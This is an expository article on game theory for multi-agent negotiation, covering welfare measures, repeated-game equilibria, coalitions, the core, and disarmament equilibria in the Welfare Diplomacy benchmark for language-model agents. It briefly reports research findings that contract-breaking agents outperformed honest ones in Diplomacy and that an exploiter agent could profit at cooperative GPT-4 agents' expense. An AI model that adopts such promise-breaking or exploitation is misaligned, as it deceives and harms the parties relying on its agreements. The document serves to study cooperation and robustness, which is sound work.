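# Stable cooperation and resistance to exploitation in multi-agent negotiation games with welfare objectives

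## What is a negotiation game with a welfare objective?

In a negotiation game, players can talk, make offers and reach agreements before they move, and each player's result depends on what all of them do. Social scientists use these games as simple models of trade, arms control or the sharing of a common resource. AI researchers use them to test whether artificial agents can reach agreements that leave everyone better off, and whether those agreements hold when a player would profit by breaking them. The game has a welfare objective when a player or an experimenter scores the outcome by how well off the players are.

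### Conflict, common purpose and the games in between

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs (the numbers that record how well each player did) always add up to the same total, so a gain for one player is a loss for someone else. Chess is zero-sum, and its two players have nothing to bargain about because no result is better for both. In a purely cooperative game, all the players want the same thing. One example is Hanabi, a card game often used to test AI, in which all players share one score. Communication helps the players in such a game, but nobody has a reason to lie or haggle.

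Negotiation is called for in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* that most AI research on games has dealt with two-player zero-sum contests, which are easier to analyse mathematically but leave no room for alliances. In many real situations, they note, goals align only partly.

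The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, ran an experiment in early 1950 in which two of their colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row. The usual payoffs are below, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

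| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first player therefore does better by defecting in either case. The second player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game, with any number of players, in which each player gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

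Letting the two players talk first doesn't change their payoffs. They can promise each other to cooperate, but each still gets 5 instead of 3 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. For the agreement to hold, they need a reason to keep it that comes from outside that single round, such as a court, their reputations, or the prospect of meeting again.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player does in every situation the game can reach. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy is a single move. In a long game with messages, it also covers how the player responds if an ally breaks a promise, and that response may determine whether the ally risks breaking it.

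A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection rises from 3 to 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both players would gain by switching from mutual defection to cooperation together, so an equilibrium can still be vulnerable to a coalition, a set of players who coordinate their actions.

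An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Of the four outcomes in the table, only mutual defection, the game's one equilibrium, is not Pareto-efficient. The outcomes in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 are efficient, so efficiency doesn't guarantee that both players do decently. Judging that requires a way to score each outcome for the group as a whole.

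### Three ways to score a group

A measure of social welfare combines all players' payoffs into a single number. Three common measures are the sum of the payoffs (utilitarian welfare), the smallest payoff (egalitarian welfare) and the product of the payoffs (Nash welfare). Here they are for three players and three possible outcomes.

| Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | 12 | 1 | 10 |
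| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The sum ranks the outcome that leaves the third player with nothing highest and the equal split lowest. The minimum and the product reverse that order. These two measures can also give different rankings. The equal split (2, 2, 2) has a higher minimum than (10, 10, 1), 2 against 1, but a lower product, 8 against 100. The product is a compromise of sorts, since it tends to rise with the total but is reduced when any player gets little. If any player gets zero, the product is zero, whatever the others have.

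The full definition of Nash welfare has one more ingredient. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, write it as

$$w^{\mathrm{Nash}} = \prod_i (u_i - d_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff that player $i$ can expect and $d_i$ is that player's "disagreement point", the fallback level from which the measure counts gains. The table above sets every fallback to 0, and so do Mukobi and colleagues in their experiments. The choice is not harmless. If each player could get 1 without any deal, then (10, 1, 1) scores 9 × 0 × 0 = 0, because two of the three have gained nothing from the agreement, while (3, 3, 3) scores 8. The outcome (10, 10, 0) drops out altogether, since the third player does worse than with no deal and would not sign.

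The product of seven players' payoffs quickly becomes hard to interpret, so Mukobi and colleagues report its seventh root, which is on the same scale as one player's payoff. In the three-player table, the corresponding cube root is 3 for the equal split and about 2.2 for (10, 1, 1).

Besides favoring balanced outcomes, the product has the practical advantage that its ranking of outcomes does not depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. Counting one player's payoffs in units ten times smaller multiplies every product by ten, which leaves their order unchanged but may change the order of the sums. Mukobi and colleagues note that a good welfare measure should also rise whenever one outcome Pareto-dominates another, meaning that it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The sum always meets this condition, but the minimum does not, because it ignores gains to players who are not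 the worst off. The product can also fail to meet it when a player is at the fallback level. For example, (10, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both score zero, though two players are far better off in the first.

The choice between measures matters for tests of AI negotiators because a group can often raise its total at one member's expense. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, worked with games in which six AI agents bargain over a construction project with five open issues. Each agent has a private scoring table worth up to 100 points and a minimum it should accept. A deal passes if at least five of the six reach their minimum, and two parties hold a veto. Five agents can therefore pass a deal that leaves the sixth below its minimum. For this reason, the team tracked the lowest score and the product of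 the scores as well as the sum. The three mostly moved together, which suggests that the agents in those games were not raising the total at one party's expense.

### Whose objective is it?

"Welfare objective" is ambiguous, and a reader who takes it in the wrong sense may think an experiment is more impressive than it is.

A game can score each player on its own welfare. Each player then tries to maximise its own score and has no stake in anyone else's. "Welfare" here describes what the points represent, such as prosperity rather than conquest, and the player is still self-interested.

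A different design gives a player the goal of maximising the whole group's welfare, which changes the game itself. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs sum to 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. If both players care only about this sum, cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does (6 against 5, or 5 against 2), so the dilemma disappears and the game becomes purely cooperative. If only one player cares about the sum and the other is selfish, the group-minded player still cooperates, because 5 is more than 2, and the selfish player defects and takes all 5.

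Welfare may instead be only a measure the researcher uses to evaluate the outcome. The players pursue whatever goals the rules give them, and the researcher then calculates the sum, minimum or product of their payoffs. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used their three measures this way.

In Welfare Diplomacy, a board-game variant that Mukobi and colleagues designed to test cooperation among AI agents, welfare is both each player's own score, counted in Welfare Points, and the researchers' measure of the group, calculated as Nash welfare. No player has the group's welfare as its goal, although Mukobi and colleagues mention that one could add a "mediator" with that aim. High welfare is therefore supposed to come from bargaining among self-interested players, which is harder to achieve than good behaviour among players who already want the same thing. Players are meant to pursue only their own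 points, but one has to observe an AI agent's play to know whether it does.

### The board game behind the tests

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, designed by Allan Calhamer and first published in 1959. Each player runs one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 provinces on the map are supply centers, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each supply center it controls. Russia starts with four centers, the other powers start with three each, and the remaining twelve are unowned. Before every turn the players negotiate, often in private groups of two or three. They may say anything they like, and nothing they say or sign is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. All units are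 equally strong, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only with the support of other units. That support can come from another player's units, which is why everyone needs allies. A player who controls 18 centers after an autumn turn wins, but the surviving players may also agree to share a draw. Players are allowed to lie, though Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* warn that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies.

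Kramár and colleagues treat Diplomacy as a mixed-motive game, and Mukobi and colleagues call it zero-sum. Both descriptions fit. Two powers can share an interest against a third, so they have plenty to negotiate, but all seven together share none, because there is a single victory to win or divide. The sum of the payoffs is constant, so no agreement among all the players can raise it. Welfare Diplomacy changes this by giving each player points every year, equal to the number of supply centers it owns minus the number of military units it keeps.

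Many recent tests use language-model agents as players. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates each agent's messages and moves from a text description of the game. In the set-up of Mukobi and colleagues, a program writes out the rules, the board position, the latest orders and the messages so far. The model then produces private reasoning, a list of orders and a list of messages to the other players. It has had no special training for the game.

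### What a high score leaves open

Suppose that a group of such agents plays a mixed-motive game and achieves high welfare. We still need to know whether the cooperation lasts, meaning that the agents keep their agreements even when they could gain by breaking one, and whether a player built to profit from the others' cooperation could exploit it by joining them.

The simplest experiment is self-play, in which copies of the same agent fill every seat. It measures whether an agent can cooperate with itself, which is useful to know because many agents cannot. But it does not measure whether that cooperation is stable or whether the agent resists exploitation, as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows.

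Two agents can have identical self-play scores but differ in how much an opponent can gain by exploiting them. For example, one agent always cooperates, while another cooperates until its partner defects and then defects in every later round. When either agent plays ten rounds against a copy of itself, each copy earns 3 points a round, or 30 in all, and no pair of players can reach a higher total. Against a player that always defects, the unconditional cooperator ends with 0 points and its opponent with 50, which is 20 more than the opponent would have earned by cooperating. The retaliating agent loses the first round and then defects, so it ends with 9 points and its opponent with 14, less than half of what the opponent would have earned by cooperating. This difference doesn't appear in the self-play scores because neither agent defects against its own copy, so retaliation is never triggered.

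The retaliating agent's cooperation is also less durable than its score suggests. A partner that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth collects 27 + 5 = 32 points instead of 30, and no round is left in which to punish it. Pairing the agent with a copy of itself would not reveal this weakness either, because neither copy defects first and so they cooperate for all ten rounds.

The same gap appears in much richer games. In standard Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues built agents that sign contracts about their next moves and always honour them. These agents did well against agents that could not communicate, but fairly simple agents that signed contracts and then broke them won almost three times as often as those that honoured them. In Welfare Diplomacy, the agents that Mukobi and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4 achieved the highest Nash welfare of the language models compared,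 but a single exploiter among them could gain by making the others worse off.

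## When does an agreement among several players hold without enforcement?

An agreement that no court enforces lasts only as long as each player would rather keep it than break it, given how the others would respond. The simplest reason to keep it is that the players will meet again.

### Repetition and patience

Suppose that two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Both play like the retaliating agent in the earlier ten-round example, which never forgives a defection. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value today of a point earned next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. A player who keeps cooperating earns

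$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in each round after that, which comes to $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when $3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, or

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

So mutual cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always at least one half. A harsher threat would not lower this threshold, because a player who defects always gets at least 1.

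The change at the threshold can be abrupt. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs but the same threshold, one half. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium below one half, but many others appear at exactly one half.

The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than their reservation value can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, provided the players are patient enough. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1.

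This result shows only which outcomes are possible. Three points each per round is an equilibrium outcome, but so is one point each, since two players who expect defection forever have no reason to do anything else. Unequal deals can also be equilibria. Suppose the first player always cooperates while the second alternates between cooperating and defecting, so that the first averages about 1.5 points a round and the second about 4. With a discount factor of 0.85, the first player still does better by accepting this than by defecting and getting 1 in every later round.

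The folk theorem also doesn't help much in predicting what an observer would see. Rasmusen (1992) shows in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that equilibrium reasoning rules out almost no behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. The theorem assumes that players see each other's moves. Fudenberg and Maskin note that when players see only results that depend partly on chance, even very patient players may fall short of what perfectly patient ones could sustain.

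### A known last round

Now suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, cooperating in round nine brings no later reward, and they defect there too. The same argument applies to round eight and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction, and in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves defection in every round as the only equilibrium outcome.

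People do not generally play that way. Fudenberg and Maskin mention evidence that cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation is that if a rational player thinks there is a small chance the opponent is not a strict maximiser, the player may gain by cooperating for most of the game to preserve the relationship. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that a little doubt of this kind, introduced only near the end, restores the full range of folk-theorem results.

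A fixed ending can be harmless even without such doubts. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long finite game also has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible result above the reservation values. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round, so that the worse equilibrium can serve as a threat. The prisoner's dilemma fails this test because it has only one equilibrium. Adding a third move, "blockade", changes that:

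| | Cooperate | Defect | Blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| Blockade | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Mutual blockade is another, because a player who lifts the blockade alone drops from −2 to −3. Suppose the game lasts two rounds and the players agree to cooperate in the first, then to defect in the second if both kept their word and to blockade if either did not. Keeping the agreement yields 3 + 1 = 4, while breaking it in the first round yields 5 − 2 = 3. Cooperation therefore holds until the last round, and over ten rounds each player can collect 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 of the 30 points that full cooperation would bring.

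Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that it is enough for one player, rather than every player, to have two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. The others can then use threats to make that player choose moves that lower their own short-run payoff. Those moves may raise or lower a second player's payoff, which lets the others threaten the second player too, and so on through the group.

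Cooperation therefore depends on whether a threat of punishment remains late in the game, and an infinite game can lack one. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which mutual cooperation yields 2 for each player, mutual defection 0, and defecting against a cooperator 5. By the earlier formula, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. The discount factor starts high and falls slowly towards 0.5, so it eventually drops below 0.6 for good. Cooperation is impossible from then on, and it therefore unravels in every earlier round too, although the game never ends. If defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, the required discount factor is 0.5. The actual discount factor always stays above that, so cooperation is possible.

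Mukobi and colleagues gave Welfare Diplomacy a fixed number of years, so it has this problem too. They construct disarmament equilibria for a simplified board.

### Threats that someone would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose a chain store owns the only shop in a town and threatens a price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, the store earns 2 and the newcomer 0. If the newcomer enters, each earns 1 when the store accommodates it and −1 when the store fights. "Fight any entrant" and "stay out" form a Nash equilibrium because the newcomer does better to stay out than to face a price war, and the store loses nothing by making the threat when no one enters. But if the newcomer did enter, the store would accommodate it, since earning 1 is better than losing 1.

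Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement in 1965 to exclude such cases. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. Selten first called such equilibria "perfect" and renamed them "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1974).

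The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* analyzes a chain store facing entrants in 20 towns. In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last entrant, and by backward induction, the threat to fight isn't credible in any town. Selten called this result the chain store paradox because most people would expect the store to fight early entrants to deter later ones.

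The grim trigger passes Selten's test because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so nobody needs an extra reason to carry out the punishment. Harsher punishments are more of a problem because they may also hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an older solution for players who do not discount the future. The group punishes a defector just long enough to wipe out the gain, then returns to cooperation. Anyone who shirks the punishing, or fails to punish a shirker, becomes the next target. When players do discount the future, each further level of punishment may need a heavier penalty than the one before, and the game may not allow penalties that heavy. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add rewards for those who did their share of the punishing. This requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently. If two players' interests coincide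 completely, neither can punish the other without suffering the same loss.

Communication lets players in a negotiation game reach an agreement, but it also lets them cancel the penalty for breaking it. In the blockade game, suppose one player has just defected. The plan now calls for a round at −2 each, but both players would prefer to skip the punishment and take 1 each. If the defector foresees this, defecting yields 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 4, and the original agreement no longer holds. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate. They found that as the game gets longer, the set of surviving payoffs shrinks to either a single point or a connected part of the Pareto-efficient set.

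### When groups can deviate

Where players negotiate in private, a coalition can plan a breach together, which Nash equilibrium does not rule out.

Robert Aumann introduced a stronger notion, the strong equilibrium, in 1959 and restated it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960). A set of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can change its members' strategies so that all of them gain while everyone else's strategies stay the same. A single player counts as a coalition of one, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because any player who is cooperating would gain by defecting, and if both players are defecting, both would gain by switching to cooperation together.

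Repetition can also help an agreement hold. Aumann's main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. A result can be sustained as a strong equilibrium of the repeated game exactly when, in the single game, for every coalition, the players outside it can stop its members from all getting more than that result gives them. Three points each in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because each player can hold the other to 1 and no joint plan gives both more than 3. But Aumann also showed that some games have no such result.

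Strong equilibrium arguably demands too much because, as Moreno and Wooders (1996) point out, it requires an agreement to withstand even deviations that would not themselves hold. When two players in the one-round prisoner's dilemma agree to switch from mutual defection to cooperation, each has a reason to cheat on the new agreement immediately, so it hardly threatens the old one. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, developed coalition-proofness for players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a profitable deviation that is itself proof against further deviations by some of its members. Mutual defection meets this standard although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, so an agreement that holds may still be bad for everybody.

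The definition covers only further breaches within the deviating group. This gap matters in negotiations because, if two players leave a three-way agreement, the third may make one of them a better offer.

### A prize that any two can take

Three players, A, B and C, are dividing a prize of 1. Any two can take all of it and share it as they like. Suppose A and B settle on 0.5 each. C, who has nothing, offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Now A has nothing and offers C 0.5, which C prefers to 0.4. Whatever the division, somebody can make such an offer.

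To prove this, game theorists use the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting on its own. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits its first explicit definition to Donald Gillies and describes it as the set of outcomes "from which there is no tendency to move away". For a division $(x_A, x_B, x_C)$ to be in the core, each pair must already have at least the 1 it could take:

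$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 1, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 1.$$

Each player's share appears in two of these conditions, so adding them gives $2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \ge 3$. The three shares would have to add up to at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1, so the core is empty. Every coalition, including the grand coalition of all three, can be broken up.

Under any division, some pair of players receives less than 1 in total, and the third player cannot stop that pair from taking the prize and splitting it so that both get more. By Aumann's theorem, repeating the game therefore does not create a strong equilibrium, however patient the players are.

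There are two ways to make the core non-empty, and they have very different effects on welfare. One is to give a player a veto. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in *The Core* that, in games where each coalition wins either everything or nothing, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto, and that when some player has one, players without a veto get 0. If A must belong to every winning pair, the only stable division is (1, 0, 0), which has a Nash welfare of zero when the fallback level is zero.

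The other way is to make cooperation among all three more productive. Suppose a pair can still take 1, but all three together can produce more. If they produce 1.5, an equal split gives each player 0.5, and no pair can do better by leaving. If they produce 1.2, an equal split gives each player only 0.4, so two players can do better by leaving and taking 0.5 each. The surplus from full cooperation therefore has to be large enough for every smaller group to get at least as much as it would by leaving.

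Real players can agree even when the core is empty. Szopa (2014), in *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem*, ran an experiment with a game about three musicians who divide a fee, and three-way agreements were the most likely result even when the core was empty. Montero and Possajennikov (2022) model players who gradually adjust their demands and occasionally make random changes, and their model predicts less cooperation. When a three-player game has a core, the players' demands stay in it almost all the time. When the core is empty, they settle on a particular set of demands that cannot all be met at once. In the majority game, each player asks for half, so two players are paid and one is left out. The core shows which agreements are exposed to a better offer, but whether anyone makes that offer depends on the players.

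### Cooperation with everyone and cooperation against someone

When A and B take the prize and share it, they cooperate in the everyday sense, and they may negotiate skilfully and keep every promise to each other, but the total is still 1 and C gets nothing. No coalition can raise the total in a contest over fixed shares, though an agreement among all three players can spread the prize. When the total varies, a smaller coalition can reduce it. In the example with a total of 1.2, the pair that leaves gains 0.2 between them and the third player loses 0.4, so the group ends with 1 instead of 1.2.

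Standard Diplomacy is a fixed-sum game, so an agent that excels at it may have learned mostly how to choose which players to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues intended Welfare Diplomacy to be a game whose best equilibria depend on cooperation among all seven players and leave little use for betrayal or collusion, but they leave a measurable distinction between cooperation and collusion to future work. Counting alliances or kept promises will not distinguish the two, because both counts can be high while two players exploit a third.

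### Choosing an equilibrium and carrying out the threat

The concepts above identify which agreements can last. Usually many can, and the concepts do not explain how the players settle on the same one. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibrium unrealistically assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strategy. On one of their simplified boards, two neighbours each prefer a different efficient equilibrium because only one of them can have the province that lies between them.

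Failing to settle this can do as much harm as bad faith. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose one player follows the grim trigger and expects 3 points each, while the other follows the lopsided deal in which it defects every second round. Each is playing its part in a different equilibrium. But the first scheduled defection looks like a betrayal to the partner, who retaliates, and from then on they get at most 1 point each per round.

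The other gap concerns punishment. The calculations so far assume that a breach always brings the promised response. Real players may miss the breach, blame the wrong party or prefer not to pay the cost of retaliating. The patience threshold can take this into account. Let $q$ be the probability that a defection sets off permanent punishment, and assume that otherwise cooperation resumes as if nothing had happened. Defecting once then brings 2 extra points now and, with probability $q$, a loss of 2 points in every later round. Cooperation holds only if

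$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

If the partner always punishes defection, the discount factor must be at least the usual 0.5 for cooperation to hold. If the partner punishes one defection in four, the minimum rises to 0.8. If the partner never punishes, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

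## How does Welfare Diplomacy reward disarmament, and can disarmament be an equilibrium?

A player needs armies or fleets to punish a broken agreement in Diplomacy. Welfare Diplomacy rewards players for having none, so the players who cooperate most fully can't strike back immediately. Whether disarmament can last depends on how quickly they can rearm and how much a player who breaks the agreement can gain in the meantime.

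### Three changes to the rules

Each year of standard Diplomacy has two rounds of moves, in Spring and Fall, followed by a Winter turn in which players adjust their forces. Players who gained centers may build units, and those who lost centers must remove some. Players have no reason to keep fewer units than the rules allow.

Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules of Diplomacy. After each Winter, players receive Welfare Points equal to the number of centers they own minus the number of units they keep. The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when somebody reaches 18 centers. Each player aims to collect as many Welfare Points as it can, and there is no winner. To make this workable, players may build or disband as many units as they like in Winter (though not both in the same Winter), as long as they never have more units than centers.

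A power with five centers and five units therefore earns no points that year. With two units it earns 3. With none it earns 5, but then any neighbour with a unit can capture its centers unopposed. Players keep the points they have earned, so an invasion can reduce only what they earn later.

When one player captures a center from another, the first gains a point a year and the second loses one, so conquest doesn't change total welfare. The total rises only when players occupy unowned centers or disband units. On the standard map it can't exceed 34 points a year, one for each center. Mukobi and colleagues wrote a fixed plan that reaches this maximum. The powers peacefully divide the centers in the first year, with four for Italy and five for each of the others, and disband all their units that Winter. The plan includes no response to an invasion and serves only as a benchmark.

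Other researchers have since reused Welfare Diplomacy. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing language-model agents, includes it, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a version that lasts only four years in its experiments.

### What the new rules had to achieve

Mukobi and colleagues wanted a game in which all players can do better by cooperating and each has a selfish reason to cooperate. Specifically, they wanted some Nash equilibria to be better for at least one player, and worse for none, than other Nash equilibria of the same game. Standard Diplomacy has no such equilibria because the players' payoffs have a fixed total, which makes every outcome Pareto-efficient.

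They also wanted skilled play to depend more on the abilities that help everyone cooperate than on betrayal or on deals at a third party's expense. Standard Diplomacy doesn't meet this goal, because even an honest alliance works against the players outside it. Cicero was the first AI agent to reach human level in Diplomacy with negotiation, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that it relied on strategy and still fell short in communication and cooperation.

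Finally, the game had to contain bargaining problems, in which players disagree about which of several good agreements to choose and may all end up worse off if they fail to settle on one. In standard Diplomacy, two or three allies can face this problem, but not all seven players together.

### Why a different way of counting centers was not enough

Diplomacy players already use several scoring systems, and Mukobi and colleagues considered whether one of them would be suitable. *Tournament Scoring* (2020) describes draw-size scoring, in which an outright winner takes all the points and players who share a draw split them equally. Four players who share a draw each get a quarter of the points, but if three of them eliminate the fourth first, they each get a third.

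Sum-of-squares scoring gives each survivor a share of the pot proportional to the square of its center count. If four players remain with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, their shares are about 44, 31, 20 and 5 percent. If the leader then takes one center from the weakest player, the shares become about 49, 29, 19 and 3 percent, so all three other players lose, including the two who had no part in the fight. In the webDiplomacy forum thread *Moderate scoring systems*, a player complains that this gives strong players a huge incentive to fight over centers that have no strategic value. Both systems divide a fixed pot, so the game remains zero-sum.

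Mukobi and colleagues took a third option more seriously. The game could end after a fixed number of years, with each player scoring, say, the square root of its center count. A player with four centers would then gain 0.24 points by taking a fifth and lose 0.27 by losing one. Fighting would make less sense, because a player with equal chances of gaining or losing a center would lose points on average. The players' combined score would also no longer be fixed.

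Mukobi and colleagues object that peace would be too easy. Players might simply occupy the neutral centers and keep their armies in place until near the end. Since everyone would stay armed, they would need little trust in each other. In Welfare Diplomacy, players have to agree on when to disarm, and do so without tempting anyone to seize the undefended centers. Mukobi and colleagues did not test this comparison, which is a judgement about how people or agents would play.

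### Disarmament on a small board

Nobody has worked out the equilibria of Welfare Diplomacy on the full map, but Mukobi and colleagues analysed a toy version. Its board has $n$ central provinces, one for each player, which all border each other. Each player also has a home province, which borders only one central province, a different one for each player. Every province contains a supply center. Each player starts with one unit at home, and the neutral center next to its home counts as "its" neutral center.

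In the players' plan, each moves its unit into its neutral center in the first year and so owns two centers. Then nobody moves until the Winter of year $k$, when everyone disbands. If a player departs from the plan, the others retaliate by seizing its centers.

Before disarmament, a player has two centers and one unit and earns 1 point a year. From the Winter of year $k$ onwards it earns 2. In a game of $T$ years, each player therefore collects

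$$(k-1)\cdot 1 + (T-k+1)\cdot 2 = 2T-k+1.$$

In a ten-year game, disarming in the first Winter brings each player 20 points, and each year of delay lowers that total by one, to 11 for disarming in the last Winter. These totals follow from the formula in the appendix of *Welfare Diplomacy*. The main text describes players who wait until the last Winter as earning points only then, but the appendix is right, since those players also earn 1 point in each of the nine earlier years.

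All the players therefore prefer to disarm earlier. If they disarm in the first Winter, every center on the board earns a point every year, which is the maximum possible, so the outcome is Pareto-efficient. Showing that these plans are equilibria is harder.

### Why breaking the plan usually doesn't pay

Disarmament is easiest to sustain as an equilibrium when players wait until the last Winter to disarm. While everyone is armed, a lone unit cannot enter an occupied province, so nobody can profit by attacking. The only way to gain by deviating is to disband early, which earns a player 2 points instead of 1 that year. The next year, one opposing unit moves into the player's neutral center and another passes through to the player's home, leaving the player with no centers and no points, which cancels the gain. This retaliation takes two units, so the plan works with as few as three players.

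Earlier disarmament is riskier because the victims have no units when they are attacked. Suppose that in the Winter of year $k$ one player keeps its unit and builds a second. With two centers and two units, it earns 0 points instead of the 2 it would have earned under the plan. The next year its two units can capture at most two undefended centers. If it then disbands both units that Winter, its four centers earn 4 points instead of 2, which brings its total over the two years level with the plan. By then the others have built units in response. A year later they take back the captured centers, and after that they take the deviator's own.

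Mukobi and colleagues go through the possible positions one by one to show that the others have enough force for this. They use a few features of the board:

- A home province has only one exit. A single unit in the adjoining central province can keep whatever is inside from getting out. The others can't dislodge it, but it earns nothing from the center under it until it disbands, and then they take the center the following year.
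- To push a unit out of a central province, the others need two units against it, or three if another of the deviator's units supports it.
- If two of the others order their units into the same empty province, both units bounce back and the deviator can't enter either.

During its free year, the deviator can occupy at most one other player's home province, and players can build new units only at home. In a game of six, at least four of the five other players can therefore rearm the following Winter, which is enough to carry out these moves from every position the deviator can reach. More players only strengthen the retaliation, so Theorem 1 covers boards with six or more players, but it doesn't establish that five would be too few.

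### The one year in which it can pay

The theorem's one exception is when the agreed year of disarmament is $T-2$, two years before the last, in which case the plan can fail. A deviator that keeps one of its units for another year can sometimes hold on to four centers while the others are still fighting to recover. Its points then develop as follows.

| | Year $k$ | Year $k+1$ | Year $k+2$ | Year $k+3$ |
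|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points under the plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deviator's centers and units | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Deviator's points | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Running gain or loss from deviating | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The deviator finishes one point ahead if the game ends with year $k+2$. If the game goes on to year $k+3$, the others seize all its centers and it falls behind for good. In a ten-year game, the deviator gains that point when the players agree to disarm in year 8, getting 14 points instead of the 13 that the plan gives each player. If they agree to disarm in year 7, the others have time to punish the deviator. If they agree to disarm in year 9, the deviator has only one year to attack and can at best break even.

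A player who disarmed on schedule and rearms later is less dangerous. With one home province, the player can build only one unit in a Winter. That unit immediately loses the player a point and can capture at most one center the next year, so the player at best breaks even by the time the others return. Players who disarm in the first Winter of a ten-year game are therefore not especially vulnerable in year 8.

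This also explains why the fixed ending undermines cooperation less here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects in the last round of that game gains immediately, but an attacker in the toy game loses points before gaining any. An unarmed player who rearms in the next-to-last Winter gives up 1 point for the unit and can earn back at most 1 before the game ends. Breaking cooperation at the last minute is therefore unprofitable, so players have no reason to break it earlier in anticipation.

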